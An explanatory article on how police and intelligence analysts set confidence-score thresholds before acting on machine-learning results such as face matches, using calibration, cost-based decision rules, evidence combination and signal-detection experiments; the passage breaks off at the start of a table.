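# How analysts differ in the confidence score they need before acting

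## Confidence scores and the decision to act on them

Many machine-learning models attach a confidence score to each result. For instance, a face-matching program scores the likeness between two photographs, and a language model can score how likely its own answer is to be correct. The score is meant to indicate how reliable the result is, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, but it may not be a true probability. Police investigators, intelligence analysts, fraud examiners and others who work with these results have to decide how high the score must be before they act. This level is their threshold, and it can differ between people looking at the same result.

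Suppose a small police unit is investigating a ring that ships stolen cars through a ferry port. A camera in the terminal has recorded a man talking to a freight clerk. The unit's face-matching program compares his face with custody photographs and returns a match to a local car dealer, with a score of 0.72. Ruth sees the match first and asks the ferry company for that day's passenger list. Karim sees it an hour later and sets it aside. The unit has no rule about scores, and neither analyst's decision is obviously foolish. They may interpret the score differently, one of them may know more about the dealer, or they may worry about different mistakes. They may also mean different things by "acting" on a match.

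### What the number measures

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence scores and outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 72% of the items it scores at 0.72 turn out to be true. Discrimination is a separate property, which is how well a model or a person tells true items from false ones, regardless of where the threshold is set. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of true items caught against the share of false items let through. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

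The table shows three imaginary programs. Each scored the same thirty items, fifteen of which are true, and put ten at each of three score levels.

| Program | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2: 2 of 10 true | 0.5: 5 of 10 true | 0.8: 8 of 10 true | 0.77 |
| B | 0.4: 4 of 10 true | 0.5: 5 of 10 true | 0.6: 6 of 10 true | 0.59 |
| C | 0.6: 1 of 10 true | 0.7: 5 of 10 true | 0.8: 9 of 10 true | 0.86 |

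Programs A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is of little use because its highest-scored items are hardly more likely to be true than its lowest-scored ones. Program C is badly calibrated (only one in ten of its 0.6 items is true), yet it sorts the items best. C's calibration is easy to fix by relabelling its three levels as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which keeps the items in the same order. Relabelling would not make B more useful, because its scores lack the information needed to separate its items.

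Real models show the same split. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small language model answer 10,705 test questions, of which it got about four in five right, and compared several ways of scoring the answers. For the self-score, the model wrote next to each answer the probability that the answer was correct. For the trained score, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the model's internal state at the end of each answer, using tens of thousands of answers they had already graded.

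The self-score was better calibrated, with an average gap of 0.07 between score and accuracy against 0.22 for the trained score. But it separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57 against 0.88. At a cut-off of 0.5, the self-score accepted 91.0% of the wrong answers. The trained score accepted 17.9% of them, but it also rejected roughly a quarter of the right ones. The self-score took only eight distinct values across all the answers, and no cut-off brought the accuracy of its accepted answers to 90%. A simple rescaling cut the trained score's calibration gap from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking of the answers.

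These percentages come from one model with two billion parameters, and about 98% of the questions came from a single reading test in which a supplied passage contains the answer. A larger model might well judge its own answers better. Both researchers work for the consulting company that funded the study, and their code is not public. Even without their data, the arithmetic of program B shows that a score can be calibrated yet nearly worthless for sorting.

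### False alarms, misses and the threshold

Acting on an item that turns out to be false is a false alarm, and failing to act on one that turns out to be true is a miss. Raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms and can only add misses. With program A and a threshold of 0.5, the analyst acts on twenty items, with seven false alarms and two misses. At 0.8, the analyst acts on ten, with two false alarms and seven misses. Cutting both kinds of error requires better discrimination. Program C discriminates better, and at a threshold of 0.7 it gives six false alarms and one miss.

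*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports such a trade-off for software that does the same job as the unit's. British police used the software to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in a file of about 180,000, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not in it.

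| Threshold | True matches found | True matches missed | Searches for absent people that returned a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 finds another 2.4% of the true matches, but it also raises the share of searches for people who aren't in the file that return a false match, from almost none to nearly a third. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often the person sought is in the file. Decision theory combines these factors into a formula for the best threshold.

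### Why 0.72 has no single meaning

Suppose Ruth and Karim's unit runs this program. Their score of 0.72 falls between the last two rows of the table, and subtracting one row from the other gives the share of searches in that band. About 19.5% of searches for people not in the file had their best false match between 0.70 and 0.75, while only about 0.3% of searches for people in the file had their true match there. So if the man at the terminal had an even chance of being in the file, the odds would be roughly sixty to one that a best match in that band was the wrong person, which an analyst could not tell from the score alone.

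That ratio comes from good photographs, so applying it directly to a blurred still from a port camera would be a mistake. Poor images can lower the scores of true matches, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that users may have to tune the threshold to the quality of their images. The score's meaning also varies with the person in the picture. At a threshold of 0.75, searches with photographs of Black women who were not in the file returned a false match 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for white men.

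A different program may use a different scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that a rival product made no errors of either kind on the same images at any threshold from 3052 to 3981. An analyst would hardly confuse 3500 with 0.72, but could easily assume that a score means the same thing in two programs that both score from 0 to 1.

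Taha, Hennig and Knoth (2022), in *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network*, found that two equally accurate models can need very different confidence thresholds. They computed a score between 0 and 1 from the gap between a model's two highest output values, and applied it to one model that extracts relations from text and another that tells cats from dogs. Both models scored 0.92 on the F-measure, a standard measure of accuracy. Letting through only 10% of each model's errors required a threshold of 0.99 for the text model and 0.78 for the image model. A result with a score of 0.85 would therefore pass for the image model but fall well short of the text model's threshold. The researchers concluded that no universal threshold exists and that users must find one for each model.

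Their paper also makes a more hopeful claim, that a threshold found for a given model stays valid for new data. The evidence for this is thin. They found that the threshold stayed the same across random samples of different sizes from a test set, but random samples from one set are bound to resemble each other. Alves and Vermeersch ran a harder test, applying their trained score, unchanged, to six collections of questions not used in its training. At the same cut-off of 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%, and the share of right answers that passed fell from 76% to 63%. The new questions were also harder for the language model, and the two researchers could not separate that effect from a shift in the scores themselves. Either way, a team needs to recheck its threshold when the material changes, as well as when the model does.

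Confidence settings are hard to compare between teams that may use different software or images. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* gives the settings of British forces that scan faces in live crowds: 0.64 for London's Metropolitan Police and for South Wales, and a similarity score of 55 for Essex. The gap shows a difference in caution only if the forces run the same software on similar images. Ruth and Karim are easier to compare because they looked at the same match from the same program.

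### The same score in two places in a storyline

Ruth and Karim are also assembling a storyline, the account of people and events that an analyst puts together from separate items. In theirs, thieves steal cars to order for the dealer, a driver takes them to the port, and the freight clerk alters the export papers. Suppose two matches are relevant to this account, both with a score of 0.72.

One match places the driver in the terminal café on a Tuesday in March. His ticket, his phone records and a customs officer already put him at the port that day, so the match adds only that he was in the café. If it is wrong, the unit deletes a line. The other match, from the terminal camera, places the dealer beside the clerk and is the only evidence connecting the two men. Without that match, the unit has a gang of thieves and a dishonest clerk, but no reason to think that either knew of the other.

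Storyline criticality is how much the account would change if an item were wrong or left out. It is low for the café and high for the terminal. High criticality does not by itself justify a higher threshold, because it increases the harm from both false alarms and misses. If the terminal match is false and the unit relies on it, the unit may spend months on a conspiracy that never existed. If the match is true and the unit ignores it, the real conspiracy stays hidden. The threshold should rise if criticality increases the harm from a false alarm more than the harm from a miss, and fall if the reverse is true. Criticality is a stronger reason to check the item first than to raise the threshold.

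An item's criticality can change as new evidence comes in. If the unit later finds a string of phone calls between the dealer and the clerk, the terminal match becomes a minor detail. Criticality is also distinct from how likely the item is to be true. The café match is more likely to be correct than the terminal match, because independent evidence already puts the driver at the port. The program's score doesn't include evidence such as tickets or phone records, so an analyst has to take it into account.

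### What the analyst means to do

A match can lead to several actions. The analyst can look further, by comparing the photographs by eye or sending for a passenger list. She can pass the match on to a colleague, or state in a report that the dealer met the clerk. The police can make an arrest or search the dealer's premises. A false alarm wastes a few minutes if the analyst only compares the photographs, but an innocent man loses his liberty if the police arrest him.

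According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the face-matching test, police treat matches from the Police National Database as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator assesses the returned images by eye and passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, and the police must seek corroboration before making any operational decision. Alves and Vermeersch similarly argue that automated work needs a stricter accuracy target when an error would put a wrong entry in a patient's record than when it would mislabel a support ticket, which someone can easily correct.

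So a threshold is incomplete until someone names the action it applies to. Ruth took about the smallest step open to her. Karim may have meant only that he would not put the match in a report. If so, and if Ruth would not have reported it either, they do not disagree about thresholds. Testing whether analysts differ requires holding the action, the model and the other evidence constant.

### Three open questions

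Suppose that Ruth and Karim do all that and still disagree about whether to act on a score of 0.72. We then need to ask why their thresholds differ, how much the difference harms the unit, and who should set the threshold. There is little direct evidence on working analysts' thresholds. Interviews with analysts help a little, but much of the other evidence comes from radiologists, judges and laboratory volunteers, whose work only partly resembles Ruth and Karim's.

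The drawbacks of a threshold are hard to measure even when it has been changed. For *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the journalists Wilding and Boffey obtained documents about one such change. Police chiefs ordered a higher threshold after a warning in September 2024 that the Police National Database's face matching produced more false matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a possible match dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The two percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were true, so nobody can tell from them whether the higher threshold made police miss suspects or spared them wasted work.

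That episode was also a dispute over who sets the threshold. Police forces wanted leads, while the people in the custody photographs had an interest in not becoming suspects by mistake. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) had already noted that those who run a surveillance system may care most about misses, and those under surveillance about false alarms. They asked developers to publish the threshold behind their reported results and their reasons for choosing it. But a developer cannot foresee every use of the model. According to PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition*, Suffolk Police keep the threshold for live face matching at 0.55 or above where they can, but let an authorised officer go lower, for example immediately after a terrorist attack.

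## The threshold that costs and evidence imply

How likely an item must be before it is worth acting on depends on how much each kind of error costs. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, both in the same unit, and let p be the probability that the item is true. An analyst who acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C. An analyst who does nothing is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × M. Acting costs less when (1 − p) × C is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to:

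p > C/(C + M)

If the two errors cost the same, the analyst should act on anything more likely to be true than false. The threshold rises to 0.75 if a false alarm costs three times as much as a miss, and falls to 0.25 if the reverse is true. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

In this rule, p is the probability after the analyst has combined the score with everything else she knows. C/(C + M) is therefore the threshold for that combined probability, and the threshold she applies to the score alone may be higher or lower.

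### The rule in law, medicine and machine learning

The law professor John Kaplan proposed the rule for courts in 1968. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give his version as "convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di)", where Di is the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Multiplying top and bottom by Di gives Di/(Di + Dg), which is C/(C + M) in different notation. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) works through a murder case in which a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, so the judge should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

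Doctors face the same choice with a patient who may have a disease. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a threshold for treating such patients. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing the patient first.

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derived a more general formula for machine learning that includes the costs of correct decisions. These costs are often not zero, since treating a sick patient is expensive and sometimes fails. The simple formula still works if C is the extra cost of acting on a false item rather than leaving it alone, and M is the extra cost of ignoring a true item rather than acting on it. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* lists costs of 95 for a missed disease, 15 for a treated disease, 5 for an unneeded treatment and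 0 for a healthy person left alone. M is then 95 − 15 = 80 and C is 5 − 0 = 5, so the doctor should treat at any probability above 5/(5 + 80), or about 0.06.

Defining the costs this way also deals with an old objection to Kaplan, who counted only the harm of wrong verdicts. According to Günther, Kaplan's critics assumed that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal may differ in value. Günther replies that they do not, because each gives the defendant what he deserves. An analyst doesn't need to take sides, because C and M already include any difference in value between the two kinds of correct decision.

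### How criticality moves the threshold

The unit asks for a passenger list to follow up the terminal match, which is the only link between the dealer and the freight clerk. A false alarm wastes an hour, but a miss may leave the conspiracy hidden. With C = 1 for a false alarm and M = 9 for a miss, the threshold is 0.1.

Stating in a report that the dealer met the clerk requires a higher threshold than following up the match, because a false statement could send the inquiry after the wrong man for months. Leaving out a true statement does little harm as long as someone is still working on the lead, because the next report can include it. With C = 9 and M = 1, the threshold is 0.9. If the match has a 72% chance of being true, the unit should follow it up but leave it out of the report.

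Now suppose the unit finds the phone calls between the two men, which make the match less critical. Missing the lead does less harm, so M for the follow-up might fall from 9 to 3, which raises that threshold from 0.1 to 0.25. A false statement in the report also does less harm, because the storyline no longer depends on it. If C for the report falls from 9 to 3, that threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.75, so lower criticality raises the follow-up threshold but lowers the report threshold.

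Legal writers also disagree about whether a heavier punishment calls for stronger or weaker evidence. Günther argues for stronger evidence, since convicting an innocent person then does more harm. A blog post, The Big Questions' *How to Be Reasonable* (2016), argues the reverse: a juror should demand very strong evidence when the penalty is a year in jail and accept fairly weak evidence when it is fifty years. It reasons that a light penalty deters too few crimes to be worth convicting an innocent person for. Both arguments weigh false alarms against misses, but they differ on what to include in M. Günther excludes deterrence by assumption, so a heavier sentence raises C and leaves M unchanged. The blog post includes deterrence, and its conclusion follows if a heavier sentence raises M faster than C.

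The effect of stakes is easier to see when costs are in money. Elkan describes a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the customer is annoyed. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it when the payment is legitimate. So the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 0.40, a $100 payment above 0.15 and a $1,000 payment above 0.04. It should therefore refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate. The documentation of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, has a similar example in which costs depend on the amount of each transaction.

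The bank's refusal stops the payment, but Ruth may learn nothing from a passenger list even if the match is true. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends the medical rule to treatments that sometimes fail, and the same adjustment works for leads. If following up a true match succeeds half the time, acting saves half of M on average. M for the terminal match is then effectively 4.5, and the threshold for following it up rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

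### When to check first

Ruth can also check a match before deciding whether to act on it. Assume for now that a check costs k and always gives the right answer, so k is her only cost. Checking is better than ignoring the match if k is less than p × M, or equivalently if p is above k/M. It is better than acting at once if k is less than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p is below 1 − k/C. The checking range lies between those two limits.

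| Cost of a false alarm (C) | Cost of a miss (M) | Threshold if no check is possible | Checking range if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | none |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.1 to 0.99 |

The first three rows have the same threshold but call for different behaviour. When both errors cost 2, a check that costs 1 is never worth having. When both errors cost 100, the analyst should check almost everything. So criticality that raises the cost of both errors calls for more checking, even when the threshold stays the same.

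A check is also pointless if acting costs no more than checking. For the passenger list, C = 1, so the unit loses nothing by sending the request straight away instead of having someone examine the photographs first, at a cost of 1.

Pauker and Kassirer called the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. They allowed for tests that are unreliable or risky, which matters for analysts because comparing two photographs by eye is far from perfect. Medical Algorithms' *Testing and test treatment thresholds* gives formulas for a test that can be wrong but does the patient no harm. If a check is wrong 10% of the time, both for true items and for false ones, the range for equally costly errors is 0.1 to 0.9 even when the check is free, however high the stakes. If the check costs 1, the range is 0.2 to 0.8 when C = M = 10 and 0.11 to 0.89 when C = M = 100. Beyond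 a certain point, raising the stakes hardly widens the range, and the analyst needs a better check to widen it further.

These formulas treat the result of a check as yes or no, but many checks give a graded result. An analyst may find two faces very alike or only vaguely alike. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that reducing graded medical tests to yes or no makes the two-threshold model recommend too little testing, because the best cut-off for a test depends on how probable the disease was before the test. The same should hold for photographs. If Ruth already thinks the match is probably right, she should need a clearer mismatch to drop it than if she had started out doubtful.

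### One standard, several score thresholds

Suppose the program is calibrated and the unit is deciding whether to enter the terminal match in its case file as a probable identification. A wrong entry is three times as bad as a missing one, so the all-evidence threshold is 0.75. Ruth and Karim accept both the threshold and the score, but they can still reach opposite decisions if they know different things about the dealer.

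The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the chance that an item is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 0.75 is odds of 3, and 0.5 is odds of 1. An analyst with evidence independent of the score multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the item were true than if it were false.

Ruth has a customs officer's note that a car from the dealer's showroom was in the port that morning. She thinks such a note is twice as likely if the man at the terminal is the dealer than if he is someone else, so it doubles her odds. To reach odds of 3, she needs a score of 0.6, which is odds of 1.5. Karim knows that the dealer has a brother who looks like him and works nearby, which halves his odds. To reach the same odds of 3, he needs a score of about 0.86, which is odds of 6.

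| Other evidence | Score needed to reach 0.75 | Probability at a score of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Halves the odds | 0.86 | 0.56 |

At a score of 0.72, Ruth should enter the match and Karim should leave it out. They are applying the same standard to different evidence, though someone who saw only the scores would conclude that Ruth is bold and Karim cautious. If they share their evidence, the two pieces cancel out, the probability returns to 0.72, and neither should enter the match.

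Much of what people call experience probably works this way. An analyst who has worked on car crime for ten years knows more about dealers, ports and relatives than a newcomer does. That knowledge can justify a lower score threshold for some matches and a higher one for others, but it doesn't justify a lower threshold for all of them.

In a 2024 study from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, British national security decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-derived findings when non-AI sources supported them (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*). That makes sense under the odds rule, provided the other source is independent.

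### When the adjustment goes wrong

Ruth's calculation fails if the program has already used her evidence. Suppose it also takes in records of cars at the port and raises its scores because of them, so the 0.72 includes the customs note. If she doubles the odds again, she counts the note twice, gets 0.84 and enters the match, although the correct figure is 0.72, which is below the threshold. If the program has used only some of what she knows, the correct figure is between 0.72 and 0.84, and she can't work it out without knowing what went into the score.

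This is a realistic worry in computer security, where the scores often draw on what an analyst would look at. Google Cloud says the confidence score on alerts from its threat-monitoring service combines many weak signals, in a way that mirrors the questions an analyst might ask. If an analyst reads the alert, notices the same signals and becomes more confident, they are counting those signals twice.

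A confidence score can also reflect the costs of error. The software company Sumo Logic scores groups of security alerts, and its *Global Intelligence for Security Insights* says the score expresses confidence that the group is "actionable". Whether something is worth acting on depends partly on the costs of error, so a security team that applies C/(C + M) to such a score may be counting those costs twice. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* similarly warns that if the definition of a disease includes the harm that treatment should prevent, the classic threshold counts that harm in both the probability and the costs.

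A miscalibrated score can lead an analyst to the wrong decision even if her own evidence is sound. In the table of imaginary programs, program C gives a score of 0.7 to items that are true only half the time. An analyst who takes that score at face value and has evidence that doubles the odds would arrive at a probability of 0.82 and act. If she started from the true figure of 0.5, she would get 0.67 and hold back. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a common type of model, tend to give scores that are too close to 0 or 1 but still rank items in roughly the right order. He suggests finding by trial which score corresponds to the probability that the costs require. This gives a cut-off for acting on the score alone, but an analyst who wants to add her own evidence needs the probability that corresponds to each score.

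The proportion of true items can also differ between where developers calibrated a program and where analysts use it. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting to this, assuming that only the proportion changes and that true items and false items each look the same as before. If half the items were true during calibration but only one in ten is true at the port, a score of 0.75 means a probability of 0.25, and the analyst needs a score of about 0.96 to be 75% sure.

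The police software is an extreme case. If the odds against the terminal match are sixty to one, Ruth's customs note improves them only to thirty to one. To reach 0.75, she would need evidence that multiplied the original odds by about 180. On the match alone, even asking for the passenger list would make sense only if missing the conspiracy would be at least sixty times as bad as wasting an hour.

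### When there is too much to review

The calculation so far assumes that the unit has time to act on every match that deserves it, but intelligence analysts often lack that time. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, built a model of this problem for RAND, an American research organisation. They doubted that C/(C + M) would be much use in intelligence, because the two costs are hard to express on the same scale. A false missile warning disrupts a base's work, while a missed attack kills people and destroys equipment. Their model avoids having to put a value on a miss by treating the analyst's time as fixed and calculating how many useful items she will find in it.

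In their example, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are useful, and has time to look at 100. Choosing at random, she finds one useful image every ten days. They then give her one of two imaginary systems that flag images as useful:

| System | Useful images flagged | Useless images left unflagged | Overall accuracy | Useful images found per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 98% | 98% | 3 |
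| 2 | 10% | 99% | 99% | 1 |

System 2 is more accurate overall, mainly because it flags fewer useless images, and nearly all the images are useless. But System 1 finds three times as many useful images. With System 1, the analyst could also match her old rate of one find every ten days by looking at only about three images a day.

System 1 flags about 206 images, six of them useful. The analyst has time to review roughly half of the flagged images and picks them at random. She would do better with a higher threshold that flagged only the most promising 100. Ish and colleagues show that the best threshold generally flags exactly as many items as the analyst can review. If the system flags more, weaker items dilute the pool she picks from, and if it flags fewer, she spends her remaining time on unflagged items without the system's help. The proof assumes that each further batch of flagged items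 contains a smaller share of useful ones than the last, which is true of any system that ranks items sensibly.

Workload alone can therefore make two thresholds differ. If Ruth receives forty matches a day and can follow up ten, her cut-off is the score of the tenth-best match. Karim, with twelve matches and the same amount of time, will set a much lower cut-off. Both cut-offs should change with the workload, and Ish and colleagues recommend retuning a system whenever the time available to handle its output changes.

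The cost rule is still useful here, even if C and M are rough guesses. If Ruth's tenth match is well above C/(C + M), she is skipping matches that would be worth the effort, and the unit has a case for more staff. If the tenth match is below it, she should stop early and do something else. RAND's cut-off can be very low, because reviewing the images that System 1 flags is the best use of the analyst's time even though only about 3% of them are useful.

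The model leaves out much of what makes analysts differ. Ish and colleagues assume that every item takes equally long to review, that an item is either useful or not, and that the analyst can't tell which flagged items look promising. They acknowledge that none of these assumptions is quite realistic. An analyst with evidence of her own can reorder the queue, and she should also consider how critical each item is. Suppose the café match has a 90% chance of being true and missing it would cost 1, while another match has a 30% chance and missing it would cost 9. If each takes an hour to follow up, the expected saving is larger for the second match (2.7 against 0.9, before subtracting the cost of false alarms), so Ruth should start with that one, even though it is less likely to be true.

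### Telling justified differences from unjustified ones

Differences in the stakes, the other evidence, the analyst's skill or the time available can justify different score thresholds. To test a disagreement, the unit can try to remove each of these differences and see whether the analysts still disagree.

To set out the stakes, Ruth and Karim should first name the action they have in mind, then write down how bad each error would be for the unit and the people it investigates. If Karim sets matches aside because a false alarm would embarrass him, he is using a value of C that nobody else has agreed to. Writing the values down also reveals inconsistencies in one person's judgments. *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and Utility of Erroneous Acquittals* reports that jurors who state how certain they need to be before convicting give a different figure from the one implied by the values they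 place on the four possible outcomes. The paper attributes this to their uncertainty about which wrong verdict is worse. An analyst who says she needs to be 90% sure, but rates a miss as bad as a false alarm, has the same problem.

To compare their evidence, each analyst should say what they know beyond the score, how far it shifts the odds, and whether the program has already used it. Sharing those answers would settle Ruth and Karim's disagreement over the case file.

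Skill is harder for analysts to exchange. Suppose two analysts compare the photographs by eye for a match whose true probability is 0.2, and the threshold for following it up is 0.1. Both think the faces look different. Ruth is good at faces, so her impression divides the odds by 10 and leaves a probability of about 0.02. Karim is poor at them, so his divides the odds by only 1.5 and leaves about 0.14. Ruth should drop the match, but Karim should follow it up and would be wrong to copy her confidence. The unit needs records of how often each analyst has been right, because people may misjudge their own skill. Skill can explain real differences in professional practice, as a study of radiologists discussed later illustrates.

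Capacity is the easiest to check. If Ruth would go as low as Karim on a quiet day, the difference comes from her workload.

The remaining differences may come from habit, mood or a misreading of the score. Karim may have carried over a cut-off of 0.8 from software that the unit no longer uses. Ruth may be more willing to act on a Monday than on a Friday, or may read 0.72 as a 72% chance when it is not. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, claims that intelligence analysts often depart from their colleagues' decisions, from their own earlier decisions and from rules they say they follow. The claim introduces a proposed project, so it is a reason to look for such inconsistency, not a measurement of it. A unit can look for it by slipping an old match back into an analyst's queue, with the same file and a similar workload. If she decides differently and cannot point to anything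 that has changed, she did not apply the same standard both times.

Comparing two analysts gives a less clear result. If Karim has Ruth's notes, task and workload, and a similar record with faces, but still sets the match aside, at least one of them has a misplaced threshold, which leads to avoidable errors. To find out whose, the unit has to check the costs again and how often matches with similar scores have proved correct.

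## Laboratory experiments on where people set the cut-off

In a police unit it is hard to tell whether Ruth's threshold or Karim's is misplaced, because nobody has agreed how much each kind of error matters and many matches are never confirmed or ruled out. In a laboratory, researchers set the penalty for each error and know which items are true, so they can calculate the best threshold and compare it with the one each volunteer chooses. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the penalty for a miss, and see whether the threshold moves. The drawback is that the volunteers are usually students or members of the public, who play for small sums and judge items that aren't part of a larger case.

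### The criterion

Most of these experiments use signal detection theory, a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions whose standard textbook is by Green and Swets (1966). In this model, each item gives the observer an impression of some strength. The strengths for false items form a bell curve, and those for true items form another bell curve higher on the scale. The curves overlap, so some false items look more convincing than some true ones. Sensitivity, a measure of discrimination, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength at which the observer starts to answer yes, so it is a threshold applied to the observer's own impressions.

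Suppose Ruth compares photographs by eye. Her impressions of false matches centre on 0 and those of true matches centre on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. This is good discrimination, equivalent to an AUC of 0.92. If half the matches are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, her best criterion is 1, midway between the peaks.

For unequal costs, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the standard formula. With C and M as before, and p now standing for the share of items that are true, it becomes:

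β = (C/M) × (1 − p)/p

Here β is the likelihood ratio of an impression exactly at the criterion. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss and half the matches are true, β is 3. The criterion on Ruth's scale is then 1.55, where a match has a 75% chance of being true, as the C/(C + M) rule requires. If only one match in five were true, β would be 12 and the criterion would be 2.24.

The table shows what happens if Ruth judges 1,000 true matches and 1,000 false ones at these costs.

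| Criterion | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (best for equal costs) | 159 | 159 | 636 |
| 1.27 (halfway) | 102 | 233 | 539 |
| 1.55 (best for these costs) | 61 | 326 | 509 |
| 2.10 (too far) | 18 | 540 | 594 |

Moving the cut-off halfway to its best position gives about three-quarters of the benefit. Moving it the rest of the way saves only 30 more units over 2,000 matches, a gain too small for anyone to notice from experience alone.

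### How far people move it

People tend to adjust their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough. Botzer and colleagues review several decades of experiments, some on factory inspection and one on reading dental X-rays. People raised the criterion when true items were rarer or false alarms had worse consequences, and lowered it in the opposite cases. But they set it too low when the best criterion was high, and too high when it was low. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the β in the formula.

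An analyst with the same habit would be too cautious on some tasks and too bold on others. In the earlier example, the best threshold was 0.1 for requesting a passenger list and 0.9 for stating in a report that the dealer met the clerk. If Ruth adjusted too little, she might use 0.25 and 0.75 instead. She would then follow up too few leads and put too many doubtful statements in her reports.

### Bold and cautious people

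Some people consistently lean towards saying they recognise an item, or towards saying they don't, at least in memory tests. In *Response bias in recognition memory as a cognitive trait*, Kantner and Lindsay (2012) had 41 psychology students study 48 words, then showed them 96 words and asked which ones they had seen before. Ten minutes later the students repeated both steps with different words. Nobody told them whether it was worse to miss a word they had studied or to claim to recognise one they hadn't.

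On average the students favoured neither "old" nor "new", but individuals differed widely. In one test, the most cautious student recognised 44% of the old words and wrongly accepted 2% of the new ones, while the boldest recognised 92% and wrongly accepted 73%. After adjusting for how well each student told old words from new, the correlation between students' criteria in the two tests was 0.67, nearly as high as the average correlation between two halves of a single test (0.73). In a second experiment, with 46 students and a week between tests, the correlation between tests was 0.73. Students' criteria in one test therefore account for roughly half of the variation in their criteria in the other.

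It is less clear how far this tendency extends beyond memory for words. Kantner and Lindsay expected cautious students to be cautious about general knowledge too, for instance by giving a wider range of years for Elvis Presley's death, but they found no such relationship. A low cut-off did predict false recall in another memory task, but only weakly. So Ruth and Karim may well have lasting habits about how much evidence they want, but a word test would be a poor way to find out how either of them treats a face match.

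People also differ widely in how far they shift the criterion when circumstances change. Layher (2022), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, treats this willingness to shift as a separate, stable trait. If that is right, two analysts could agree on routine matches but disagree on important ones, because one adjusts to the stakes and the other hardly does. A unit that compared its analysts only on routine work would miss this difference.

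### Setting the threshold of an alert

In the memory tests, researchers had to infer each person's criterion from their answers. Botzer and colleagues let people set a threshold directly, which is closer to what an analyst does when she chooses the score at which a program alerts her. Their volunteers were 72 industrial engineering students acting as quality inspectors. A system measured the density of the raw material for each product, then showed a red signal if the density was above a threshold and a green one if it was below. The student saw only the colour, decided whether to make the product or stop it, and immediately learned whether she was right.

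Each student set the threshold by moving a marker along a bar, and could move it again after every ten products. After a practice batch, each worked through four batches of 40 products. The share of faulty products was either 15% or 85%. In some batches students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in the others the penalties were reversed. The screen showed these figures throughout. To work out the best threshold, students also needed to know how well the system could tell faulty products from intact ones, which they were not shown directly.

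The researchers gave three groups different help with positioning the marker. One group got no extra information. For each position of the marker, the second group saw the share of faulty products that would get a red signal and the share of intact products that would get a green one. The third saw the share of red-signal products that would be faulty and the share of green-signal products that would be intact.

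The table compares the best settings with the average settings of the two groups that received extra figures. The scale is the natural logarithm of β. At 0, a value at the threshold is equally likely to occur for a faulty product and an intact one, and higher numbers mean fewer red signals.

| Faulty products | Costlier error | Best setting | Group shown how trustworthy each colour was | Group shown how many faulty and intact products the system got right |
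|---|---|---|---|---|
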